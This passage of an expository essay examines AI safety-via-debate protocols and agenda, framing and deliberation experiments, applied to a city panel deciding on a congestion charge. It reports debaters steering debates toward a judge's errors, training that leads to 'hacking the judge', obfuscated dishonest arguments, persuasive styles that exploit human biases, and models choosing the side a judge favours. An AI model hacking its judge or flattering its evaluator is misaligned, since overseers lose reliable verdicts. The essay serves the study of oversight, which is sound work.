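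Finally, the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues warn that if one debater is much stronger, it may tell lies that the other can't refute. Two copies of the same model are equally able, but one may still have the harder task, which later turned out to be a serious problem.

### One claim out of 81

Suppose the claimant says that a £5 charge would cut traffic in the centre by at least 10% in its first year. It supports this with three sub-claims: that the charge would put off enough drivers, that the buses could carry them, and that exemptions wouldn't undo the effect. The argument depends on all three. The challenger disputes one, the claimant supports that one with three more, and this continues until there are four levels of sub-claims. The debate could end on any of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 claims, and the judge checks only the one it ends on. With q sub-claims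 per claim and d levels, the number is qᵈ. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) analyses trees of this kind.

The judge can ignore the other 80 claims and still reach the right verdict. If the original claim is false, at least one of its three sub-claims must be false. An optimal challenger picks a false sub-claim at each level until it reaches a false final claim, which the judge rejects. If the original claim is true and the claimant has supported it with true sub-claims throughout, every route ends at a true claim, so the challenger can't win.

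This depends on a highly reliable judge. Suppose the whole argument is true and the judge gets each final claim right 99% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of at least one error among the 81 final claims is 1 − 0.99⁸¹, or about 56%. If the debate ended on a claim picked at random, the judge would be wrong only 1% of the time. But a challenger that can predict the judge's errors will steer the debate to one. A dishonest claimant can similarly build an argument whose only false claim is one the judge will believe. The judge's average accuracy therefore matters less than its accuracy on the claim it judges worst among those a debater can reach.

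Training could teach debaters to find such claims. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied training with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They think that "hacking the judge is the default outcome" with current models and protocols unless designers restrict the debaters. They add that results may differ on tasks that involve value judgments.

When the judge is fallible, small procedural rules can affect who wins. In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs saw a handwritten digit and each revealed three of its pixels to a third program, the judge. One debater argued for the true digit and the other lied. When the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Without that requirement, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the figure fell to 74.4%. Under this second rule,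 the honest debater won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first.

Forecasts are hard to settle by debate even though they are factual. Debaters can check a simulation by halving it, as they did with the primes, but Irving and colleagues note that this works only if the simulation involves no chance. Otherwise, a dishonest debater can choose the chance events so that each step looks plausible but the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. A traffic forecast could mislead residents in this way even if they would accept every step.

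With claims about value, people may also disagree about how the sub-claims combine. Suppose a resident gives cleaner air a weight of +6, faster buses +3 and the cost to low-paid drivers −5. Her total is +4, so she supports the charge. If the rules require the charge to be good on every count, the challenger wins by focusing the debate on the cost to low-paid drivers. If the rules ask for a balance, the claimant can state all three weights, and the challenger has to show that one is wrong. Irving and colleagues think this second procedure works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they aren't sure it works in general.

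The theory also assumes that the resident had her weights before the debate began. If she forms them as she listens, a debate that spends every round on low-paid drivers might change the −5 to −10 and leave the other two weights unchanged. Her total would then be −1, and the choice of what to debate would have decided her vote. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could easily doubt that debate works for complex moral questions while believing that it works for telling cats from dogs.

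### When neither debater can find the flaw

An optimal challenger can always identify the false sub-claim, but real debaters often can't. As Li and colleagues recount, Elizabeth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a debater can easily produce a dishonest argument, called an obfuscated argument, that its opponent can't efficiently refute. A challenger might be confident that a traffic forecast is wrong and still lose because it can't say which of several thousand assumptions is wrong.

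Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023 for debaters with limited computing power. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the honest debater in these protocols needs only polynomial computation, and that a dishonest one gains no advantage from exponentially more. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate solves a more limited class of problems. Applied to a tree of claims, it needs only one human judgment, but the computing time still grows with the number of final claims. A tree with 81 final claims is manageable, but one with ten levels and ten sub-claims per claim would have ten billion.

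In 2025 the same three researchers published *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, judges how likely each is to be true, so it no longer has to pick out the false one. This works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't hinge on small errors in the sub-claims. Li and colleagues also caution that the estimator's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on the prover's, and that the guarantee holds on average over many questions rather than for each one. An average guarantee may be enough for training a model, but a city holding one debate about one charge needs a guarantee that covers that debate.

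The protocol that Li and colleagues propose gives a guarantee for each question. The challenger can show that the claimant's argument is too sensitive to error, in which case the claimant loses. Otherwise it picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. It doesn't have to know which sub-claim is false. The measure of sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that one can spread over the sub-claims so that every set of errors big enough to overturn the conclusion carries a weight of at least 1:

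ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ∈B tᵢ ≥ 1 for every overturning set of errors B.

If the original claim is false, one debate exposes the claimant with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. The tree with 81 final claims shows how much this depends on the rule for combining sub-claims. Suppose the claimant says that every sub-claim is true.

| A claim is true if | Weight on each sub-claim | ρ | Minimum chance of exposing a false claim in one debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
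|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sub-claims are true | 1 | 3 | 1 in 81 | 242 |
| At least two of the three are true | ½ | 1.5 | 16 in 81 | 14 |

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better with such a tree if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can consult but not look inside. In their model, all parties agree on the combining rule before the debate starts. The rule for a mathematical problem has to give the right answer, but several rules might be reasonable for judging the merits of a congestion charge. Whoever chooses one decides both what counts as a good case and how many debates it takes to catch a bad one.

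### Who has to prove what

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no items, that a judge has to inspect to decide a debate correctly. In their main technique, cross-examination, the claimant writes out every step of a calculation, and the challenger either accepts it or names one faulty step, which the judge then checks. For a calculation with s steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For about a million steps that is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step the challenger has named and three are needed to check it. More generally, for any question that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

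In cross-examination, the claimant wins unless the challenger names a real fault. This burden of proof is harmless in exact logic, where a false result always has a faulty step and an all-powerful challenger can find it, but not when the judge can't tell whether a fault is real. Suppose the debate about traffic comes down to whether commuters would switch to buses within a year, and the residents have no idea. With the same evidence and the same residents, the claim stands if the challenger has to prove that commuters wouldn't switch, but falls if the claimant has to prove that they would.

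The sensitivity test of Li and colleagues puts a heavier burden on the claimant. In one of their examples, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. A claimant that says two-thirds of the papers meet this condition has a sensitivity of 4. One that says 50 out of 99 do has a sensitivity of 50, because a single mistake among the 50 would reverse the majority. If the limit is 10, the second claimant loses even if it is right about every paper, unless it can find an argument with lower sensitivity. Li and colleagues regard this as a natural restriction on arguments that rest on fuzzy human judgment, and for training AI systems it probably is. But somebody has to set the limit in advance, and many public decisions depend on a narrow balance of evidence.

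A third possibility is that nobody knows the answer. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. If judges accept this too readily, the best strategy will be to argue that nobody can ever be certain of anything, but if they are too strict, debaters will have to guess. Irving and colleagues say designers would notice debaters pleading ignorance constantly, but might miss cases where a debater should have admitted ignorance and its opponent failed to win by pointing this out. In a vote on a charge, a finding that nobody knows would probably favour no change, so instructing judges to reward justified ignorance also helps one side.

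### What a jury can fix

Using several judges can correct the mistakes of one, but it can also make mistakes more likely. If 101 judges err independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if that chance falls to 40% on a particular claim, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. A debater that can choose which claims the debate covers will look for claims like that.

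Voudouris, Witte and Akata studied this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues summarise their argument, systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and diverse juries may reduce the risk. They consider it crucial that a jury can cope with the worst claims an adversary can reach, rather than typical ones. Diversity could help because a debater would need a claim that misleads most of the jurors. If the jurors share a bias, a claim that exploits it can mislead most of them, and a majority vote will preserve the error.

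A formula in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of AI models as judges, shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra jurors. For K jurors who are each wrong with probability ε, and whose errors have an average correlation of r, the variance of the share who are wrong is:

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)r] / K

With 101 jurors, an error rate of 40% and no correlation between their errors, the standard deviation of the share who are wrong is about 5 percentage points, so a wrong majority is rare. With a correlation of 0.2, it is about 22 points, the same as for fewer than five independent jurors. Adding more jurors at that correlation barely helps. It helps to choose people who make different mistakes, but this requires knowing something about their mistakes.

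A designer can try to find this out for factual questions by testing jurors on claims with known answers, but on a question of value there may be no mistakes to measure. A panel of drivers and a panel of bus passengers could weigh the same facts differently without either being wrong, and a designer who adjusted the mix of jurors to remove "bias" might be choosing the verdict. The theoretical case for diverse juries is about accuracy, so a city would need a different argument, based on fair representation, for deciding who should sit on its panel.

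### What remains with the designer

In theory, debate limits what a designer can do when the question is factual and the judge is sound. A company couldn't convince residents that traffic would fall by steering the debate towards its best evidence, because an optimal opponent would ignore that evidence and point out the flaw in the company's argument. To change the verdict, the company would have to weaken the opponent or exploit the judge. Both are possible, but independent researchers can test for them.

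The theory puts no such limit on the choice of what to debate. In the model behind prover-estimator debate, the thing being checked is a plan, a set of written instructions that sometimes calls for a human judgment on a particular question. A successful debate shows that the answer is the one the plan would give, not that the plan was good. If the council's plan leaves out road closures, even a faultless debate won't add them. The council could give up some of this power quite easily by letting the debaters propose their own answers.

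## Experiments on agendas and question wording without AI

The theorems about agendas describe what a designer could do with full knowledge of the voters. Real designers know much less, so experiments are needed to test whether they can still steer a group. The best-known evidence began with a vote on aircraft.

### The flying club

*Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) is Michael Levine and Charles Plott's account of a vote in a large flying club to which they both belonged. The club had to decide how many aircraft its members needed and of what types. Early meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members disagreed strongly about those that remained. The club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott wrote in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) that they had preferences of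 their own and a chance to shape the agenda.

A few hundred fleets are too many to vote on in pairs, so the club's agenda divided the remaining fleets into sets, and each vote eliminated a set. Voting on sets gives a designer opportunities that pairwise votes don't. Suppose 100 residents rank three traffic measures as follows.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
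| 40 | Closures | £5 charge | £10 charge |
| 35 | £5 charge | Closures | £10 charge |
| 25 | £10 charge | Closures | £5 charge |

Closures would beat the £5 charge by 65 to 35 and the £10 charge by 75 to 25, so they are the Condorcet winner and would win any series of pairwise votes. But suppose the council first asks residents to choose between a charge and closures. If residents vote for the side that includes their favourite, a charge wins by 60 to 40, and £5 then beats £10 by 75 to 25. If the council first asks them to choose between the £10 charge and something milder, closures win in the end.

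The trick depends on how people choose between sets. A resident might instead vote against the side that contains the measure she likes least. If everyone did this, closures would win the opening vote 100 to 0, because each resident's last choice is one of the two charges. The council's plan fails once more than ten of the 60 residents who favour a charge vote this way. Plott and Levine treated each member's way of choosing as random, which let them predict how a group would probably divide without predicting how any one member would vote.

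When the club met, the theory was untested and the designer knew little about what most members wanted. Plott (1986), in *Dimensions of Parallelism*, a review of his work on policy, recalls that the club still used the agenda and chose the fleet the agenda was meant to produce.

It is harder to say whether the agenda caused that choice. The fleet might have won anyway, and the club couldn't vote again under another agenda. A questionnaire after the decision gave the researchers some data on members' preferences, but members may have described their preferences to fit the decision they had just made. Plott believes the question can never be answered, though educated guesses are possible.

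The authors' part in the vote raises an ethical problem. By Plott's account, only one member knew that the agenda favoured a particular fleet, the one that member liked best, though the 1978 article uses "we" throughout when it describes the preferences and the opportunity. The others could read the agenda and object to it, but they had no reason to check it for bias, and they were going to live with the aircraft. The designer stood to gain from both the fleet and a successful test of the theory. Publishing the story was candid and has made the method much easier to recognise, but the members had not agreed to take part in an experiment. A council that tried out agendas on its residents would face the same objection, with more at stake.

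### The same agenda in the laboratory

To test the agenda's influence, the researchers ran a laboratory experiment. They replaced the aircraft with letters of the alphabet and promised each participant a payment that depended on which letter the group chose. Participants knew only their own payments. The researchers based the payments on the preferences club members had reported, with some changes to make the outcome harder to control through the agenda. The group had fewer options than the club, but the agenda had the same mathematical structure.

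When the researchers changed the agenda and kept the payments fixed, the groups' choices changed. Plott and Levine concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". Plott sets out two assumptions needed to say that the agenda decided the club's vote. The first is that members' preferences were close to those in the laboratory, and the second is that members turned preferences into votes in the same way as the participants did. Experiments with other preferences can address doubts about the first, and Plott reported in 1986 that several patterns had produced no exceptions so far. The second is a theory about how people behave, and how far to trust it outside the laboratory is partly a matter of judgment.

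For a public panel, these experiments establish that an agenda can change a verdict while every voter's preferences stay the same, and that the designer doesn't need to know those preferences exactly. They don't establish how often this would happen. Plott and Levine claimed control only "within a range of circumstances" whose boundaries they didn't know. Voting on letters of the alphabet also differs from voting on traffic measures, because a participant who earns most from the letter D can't learn anything in the meeting that would make D worse for her, while a resident who likes road closures may learn that an ambulance route runs through them.

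The early experiments also severely restricted conversation. Several theories, and some related experiments, suggested that an agenda would matter less as members talked more, since by talking they might notice where a sequence of votes was heading and agree to vote differently. In the traffic example, the 65 residents who prefer closures to a £5 charge could stop the council by voting for closures at the start. In *Communication and Agenda Influence*, Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) created a new experiment, called "chocolate pizza", to encourage discussion. The agenda was still "a predominant factor" in the groups' choices. Talking may have weakened its influence somewhat but evidently didn't eliminate it, so a city shouldn't assume that an afternoon's discussion will make up for a slanted agenda.

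### Returning favours to the chair

Committee members can also reward or punish whoever sets the order of business, but in one experiment this mostly increased the chair's power instead of restraining it. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2020) had committees of three vote on three proposals, one after another. Each proposal gave one member 6 points and took 2 points from each of the others, so everyone gained 2 points if all three passed.

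Purely selfish members would reject all three proposals, whatever the order. The last would fail because it helps only one member, and the other two no longer have anything to gain by supporting it. Everyone can foresee this, so voting for the second proposal would earn nothing in return, and the same goes for the first.

In practice, people returned favours. The 225 participants at the University of Konstanz played 12 rounds with changing partners and weren't allowed to talk. In some sessions a computer picked the order at random, and in others one member, the chair, chose it. Some committees voted openly and others in secret. The table shows the share of members who voted for a proposal that reduced their own points.

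| Who set the order, and how members voted | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, secret ballot | 35% | 22% | 10% |
| Chair, secret ballot | 45% | 32% | 20% |
| Computer, open ballot | 67% | 40% | 15% |
| Chair, open ballot | 75% | 51% | 28% |

Going first was a large advantage, especially when everyone could see who had helped. Members with a proposal still to come supported the first one, hoping to get something back, and the last member had little left to offer. Chairs put their own proposal first 61% of the time, second 31% and last 8%, and they put it first more often as they gained experience.

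Members whose proposals came last did hold it against the chair. In open ballots, they supported the first proposal 60% of the time if it was the chair's and 76% if it was someone else's. In secret ballots, where the chair couldn't tell who had voted against her, the figures were 19% and 48%. These gaps probably overstate the punishment, because someone else's proposal could only come first if the chair had given up first place, and some of the extra support may have been a reward for that. When the computer set the order, members in last place supported the first proposal 56% of the time in open ballots and 22% in secret ones, very close to the rates for a chair who put herself first.

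Members whose proposal came second were, if anything, more likely to support such a chair. In open ballots, 87% of them voted for her proposal, compared with 79% when the computer had put someone first. She needed only one of the other two votes, so if the two members voted independently, with 87% and 60% chances of supporting her, her proposal would pass about 95% of the time.

The chair's own sense of obligation was a better restraint. In secret ballots, chairs whose proposal had gone first and passed then voted for the third proposal 48% of the time, compared with 13% for other members in the same position. Committees with a chair also passed more proposals on average (2.16 out of three in open ballots, compared with 1.75 without a chair), although Fischbacher and Schudy found the increase statistically significant only when the chair had put her own proposal second. Since each proposal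 added 2 points to the group's total, the chair's power did the group no harm here. If each proposal had reduced the total, the same exchange of favours would have left everyone worse off.

None of this applies to a panel that votes once on one question, because there are no later votes to trade. It could apply to an assembly that votes on a list of separate schemes, such as a bus lane in one district and a cycle path in another, but only if members knew what the others wanted. In an earlier experiment that Fischbacher and Schudy discuss, where preferences were private, chairs used the order to signal their priorities and members had little opportunity to trade votes. Secret ballots are a sensible precaution for an organiser who wants the order to matter less. In committees with a chair, support fell by 47 percentage points between the first and third proposals when members voted openly,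 and by 25 points when they voted in secret.

These committee members also knew that a chair had set the order, that she had got the role by chance, and that she had to choose some order. Fischbacher and Schudy suggest that people might react more strongly to a chair who changed a default or got the position in a dubious way. The members of the flying club couldn't react, because they didn't know there was anything to punish.

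### Two ways to describe one disease

The experiments on order used payments to fix people's preferences. In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman instead kept the options fixed and changed how they were described. Students read that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another of 155 read them described as deaths.

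| Wording | The certain programme | The risky programme | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | A one-third chance that 600 will be saved, and a two-thirds chance that nobody will | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | A one-third chance that nobody will die, and a two-thirds chance that 600 will | 22% |

The rows describe the same programmes. Saving 200 out of 600 means that 400 die, and a one-third chance of saving all 600 saves 200 on average. Yet most students preferred certainty when they read about lives saved and a gamble when they read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording sets, and that they avoid risk over gains but accept it over losses.

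The effect has replicated well, though at a smaller size. In the Many Labs project, published in 2014, researchers repeated 13 psychology experiments with 36 samples of participants. The disease problem produced a standardised effect of about 0.6, compared with about 1.1 in the original study. If opinion is otherwise evenly divided, an effect of 0.6 means roughly 63% choose the certain programme under one wording and 37% under the other.

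That gap of about 27 points is close to the 25 points between first and third place in secret ballots with a chair, and well below the 47 points in open ones. The original gap of 50 points would have made the effect of wording about as large as the largest effect of order. These comparisons mean little, though, because voting for a proposal that costs the voter money differs from choosing between two imaginary programmes. The practical concern for a city is how close its panel is to the voting threshold. If 52 out of 100 residents favour a charge, three changes of mind are enough to defeat it under majority rule, compared with 21 if 70 favour it.

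The disease problem can't be used to estimate how many residents would change their minds about a charge, because it offers a choice between a certainty and a gamble, and a question about a charge may not. The students answered a brief questionnaire in class, their answers had no consequences, and nobody pointed out that if 200 people were saved, 400 would die. The result is strong evidence that a change of wording with no new information can reverse a majority among people who answer quickly and alone. The experiment did not test people who spend longer on a question together, such as a panel that meets over two weekends.

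There is also some disagreement about what should count as a framing effect. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) separates descriptions that are logically equivalent from descriptions that emphasise different considerations. A council could say that a charge will remove one car in ten or that it will leave nine in ten, and a resident who supports it under only one description has made a mistake by her own standards. If the council introduces the charge as a way to reduce asthma rather than to speed up buses, it has given her a different reason, and she may be quite right to respond to it. The second kind of framing is much more common in politics, and harder to condemn, because nobody can mention every consideration at once. A designer who wanted to influence a panel would probably use this kind.

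### When someone supplies the other wording

In public life, people usually hear more than one description of an issue. Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, tested whether this protects them from the effects of wording. Some participants saw a problem in one wording and answered alone, as Tversky and Kahneman's students had. Others saw the opposite wording as well. Still others discussed the problem in small groups before answering, with people who had read either the same wording or the opposite one.

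The familiar framing effect appeared among people who had seen one wording and answered alone. It shrank greatly, and often disappeared, among people who had seen both wordings or had talked with people who had seen the other. Discussion among people who had all seen the same wording reduced it less, so the benefit of discussion came partly from hearing the other wording, not just from thinking for longer.

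This is encouraging for debate, since a debater who loses under one description has good reason to offer another. But both sides may share a frame that neither gains by challenging. If the question is "Should drivers pay to enter the centre?", the debaters may argue only about what is fair to drivers. A resident who doesn't own a car might have asked who should get to use the streets. A mixed discussion group could raise that question if someone in it already thinks that way. But if the organisers send every resident the same leaflet a week before the panel meets, they may have created the kind of group that Druckman found less effective.

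His experiments gave participants opposite alternatives, both known to the researcher. A council that wants to apply the result first has to find the opposing descriptions. It could ask opponents of its plan to write a second version of the question, give each version to a random half of the residents, and compare the votes before and after discussion. If the gap between the two groups closed after discussion, that would suggest the residents had dealt with the difference in wording, but if it remained, the council would have a good reason not to publish a single tally.

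### Whether discussion puts options in order

Discussion might also reduce a designer's power over the order of votes, if it brings people's preferences closer to fitting a single line, a pattern that rules out majority cycles. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether discussion has this effect on preferences in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using data from Deliberative Polls. In these polls, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads briefing materials, discusses the issue in moderated groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again.

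They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit the same line. With three options, a ranking fits a line unless it puts the line's middle option last, so the middle option on the best line is the one that the fewest people rank last. If 45 out of 100 residents rank the charge last, 35 rank no change last and 20 rank closures last, the best line runs from the charge through closures to no change, and 80% of the residents fit it. If discussion persuades ten of those who ranked closures last to rank another option last instead, the figure rises to 90%.

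List and his colleagues found that this share tended to rise after deliberation. It rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants did not generally come to agree more on what to do, so such agreement alone doesn't explain the rise. More of them saw the options as lying in the same order, though they could still want opposite things.

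A higher share makes cycles less likely but doesn't rule them out. Suppose that, of 100 residents, 49 have the ranking Ruth had at the start (charge, closures, no change), 49 have Sam's (closures, no change, charge) and two have Tom's (no change, charge, closures). Ninety-eight of these rankings fit one line. But the charge beats closures by 51 to 49, closures beat no change by 98 to 2, and no change beats the charge by 51 to 49. A council that knew this could still get any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes. The study's measure is good evidence of more orderly preferences, but the agenda can still matter even when the measure is high.

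These polls are much closer to a public panel than the laboratory work is, because participants had their own preferences, the issues were real, and balanced materials gave arguments on more than one side. But comparing opinions before and after cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing materials, which everyone read and which may have supplied the line along which people ordered the options as well as the facts. Either effect would fit a larger shift on unfamiliar issues, where people had thought least about how the options relate and so had most to learn from both each other and the booklet. If a booklet presents traffic policy as a range from no charge to a high one, residents may leave agreeing that the decision is about price. Organisers could test for this by giving half the groups a booklet that arranges the same options by who gets the road space, and checking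 whether both halves end up ordering the options along the same line.

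## Experiments on AI debate with lay judges

The committee experiments measured whether a group's choice changed with the agenda, while most experiments on AI debate measure how often judges pick the answer researchers already know is correct. A city can learn from the debate experiments whether reading a debate helps people get facts right, and how much the result depends on the format, the debaters' style and training, the speaking order and how votes are counted.

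### One adviser or two debaters

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In a 2026 experiment on scientific and technological claims, Carro and colleagues gave some judges a debate and others a consultancy. They recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 responses across five versions of the procedure. Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have developed supersonic aircraft or that they haven't, and roughly half the judges in each version chose wrongly. The judges then chose between two specific statements on the same topic. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up.

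Of the 92 judges who read a debate about their pair of statements, 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement beforehand and 53 (57.6%) chose it afterwards. Nineteen switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Of the 80 judges who questioned a consultant, 41 chose the true statement before and 39 after. Consultancy nevertheless raised judges' confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

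The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so its lead at the end was only about nine points, which chance could easily produce in groups this small. The groups' changes in accuracy differed by almost 19 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. With debate, judges who began with the wrong general belief improved from 20% to 44% correct, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

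These percentages also depend on who wrote the wrong answers. The researchers made each false statement plausible and matched it to the true one in length and detail. No expert in the ten subjects checked the statements. If the false statements had been less plausible, the judges' starting percentages would probably have been higher, leaving the debaters less to correct.

People had weak opinions on most of these subjects, but in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose one that people had strong opinions on, COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they selected as judges 34 people who accepted the mainstream scientific view and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed 121 claims (for example, that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones) in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. They could question the debaters between rounds.

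| Experiment | Procedure | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | Mixed beliefs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | Mixed beliefs | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | Mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% |
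| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | Sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both the mainstream judges and the sceptics by about seven points. Consultancy misled the mainstream judges and helped the sceptics somewhat, so debate's lead over consultancy was 15 points among mainstream judges and less than five among sceptics. The smaller lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and a test of whether the two groups responded differently was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

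Judges were overconfident under both procedures. Rahman's team measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who answered "50% sure" every time would have scored 0.25, so after consultancy, judges' confidence was a misleading guide to whether they were right.

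Debate's lead over consultancy rests on an assumption about the single adviser, though. In both experiments, the consultants argued for the false answer about half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. But a model that people consult in ordinary life is rarely wrong half the time. The breakdown that Rahman and colleagues published allows a rough calculation of how much this matters. Judges ended up right in 84% of the sessions in which the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of those in which it argued for a falsehood. If a share r of consultants argue for the truth, then:

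judges' accuracy = 84r + 37(1 − r)

When r is above about 70%, this exceeds the 70.1% that debate achieved. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more reliable consultant the same way, which they might not. Still, a company comparing the two formats could make debate look better or worse by choosing how often the consultant has to defend a falsehood.

The stronger argument for a second debater is that a single adviser can talk people out of a correct answer. In 140 of the consultancies, the judge's first answer was correct and the consultant argued against it. The judge was still right at the end in only 49% of these. Nobody can say how often an adviser is "right" about a congestion charge, but a council can see that a single adviser with an agenda would meet no opposition.

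*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a format without a contest, in which AI systems work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check. In a public debate, this would give the systems considerable power over what the disagreement is about.

### How the debaters argue

Two debaters can present the same facts differently. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether presentation alone changes verdicts. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges, who hadn't read the story, had to say who did it and earned an extra 50 cents for a right answer.

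The researchers produced four plain debates, one for each story, and 64 altered ones. In an altered debate, one side argued in a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, such as the tendency to trust a longer argument or one full of technical terms, while the other side's words stayed the same. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

The first speaker won over 66.9% of judges when it had the biasing style and 49.7% when the second speaker had it. Liu and colleagues report an average shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the style (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is half the gap between those two figures.

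A shift of this size could decide a close vote. For example, a panel of 100 residents might back the congestion charge by 54 to 46 after a plain debate. If the debater against the charge gained 8.6 points from its style, the panel would instead reject the charge by about 55 to 45. If the debater for the charge gained those points, the panel would back it by about 63 to 37. The company supplying the debaters could produce either result without adding any false statements.

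However, the researchers screened the altered debates before showing them to people. Six AI models judged each one, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the side with the biasing style and none switched away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore estimate what someone can achieve by writing several versions and discarding those that fail such a screening. They probably overstate the effect of ordinary differences in style, but a company that wanted to sway a panel could screen debates in the same way.

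The figure is also accurate only if the style helps both sides equally. In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges sided with the first speaker, slightly more than when that speaker had the biasing style. Against that baseline, the style did not help the first speaker but raised the second speaker's share of judges by about 21 points. Only 72 people judged plain debates, too few to tell whether this difference is real, so the 54 to 46 panel example could be too pessimistic or too optimistic depending on who speaks first.

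No single style had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for faulty reasoning to 11.1 for length, with about 75 judges for each style. The experiment is decent evidence that the styles as a group influenced the judges, but a city couldn't use it to justify banning any one of them.

Accuracy varied far more with the story than with style. Among the 242 judges whose explanations the researchers analysed, 72% solved the easiest story and 29% the hardest, a gap of 43 points, or five times the average effect of style. Someone who wanted to make lay judges look competent or incompetent could therefore do so more effectively by choosing the stories than by polishing the arguments.

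Recognising the style offered some protection. The 88 judges who correctly named the biased side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who judged an altered debate. But 49% of the people who judged a plain debate also reported bias, nearly the same share as the 55% who reported it in an altered one. Telling residents to watch for bias might mainly make them suspicious of honest debaters.

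The problem would not have shown up in average accuracy. Judges were right about as often in the plain debates (51.4%) as in the altered ones (51.5%), because the researchers gave the style to the true and false sides equally often. A company could honestly report that figure while supplying a city with debaters that favoured one side.

### Speaking order and choice of side

Speaking order appears to matter even more than style in the detective debates, but the difference may come entirely from the difficulty of the stories. Judges found the culprit 63% of the time when the debater with the right answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to order, although they kept the order fixed within each story. The right answer came first in the two stories that judges found easiest and second in the two they found hardest. Separating the two explanations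 would require running the same stories in the opposite order.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found an advantage for the second speaker. They compared debates in which both sides wrote at the same time with debates in which the second speaker could read the first's latest argument before replying. In the latter format, the second speaker gets an extra chance to attack and the last word. Their judge was an AI model, so this is weak evidence about residents. Organisers can balance the order without knowing which speaking position is better, by having the debaters write at the same time and showing each order to half of the residents. The 2026 experiment similarly generated every debate in both orders.

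Organisers also have to decide whether debaters choose their sides. The 2025 study explored this with moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers first asked four AI models for their own answers, repeating and rewording each question, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. They then told each model about a judge whose outlook conflicted with its answer and asked which side it wanted to argue. The models tended to choose the side the judge would like.

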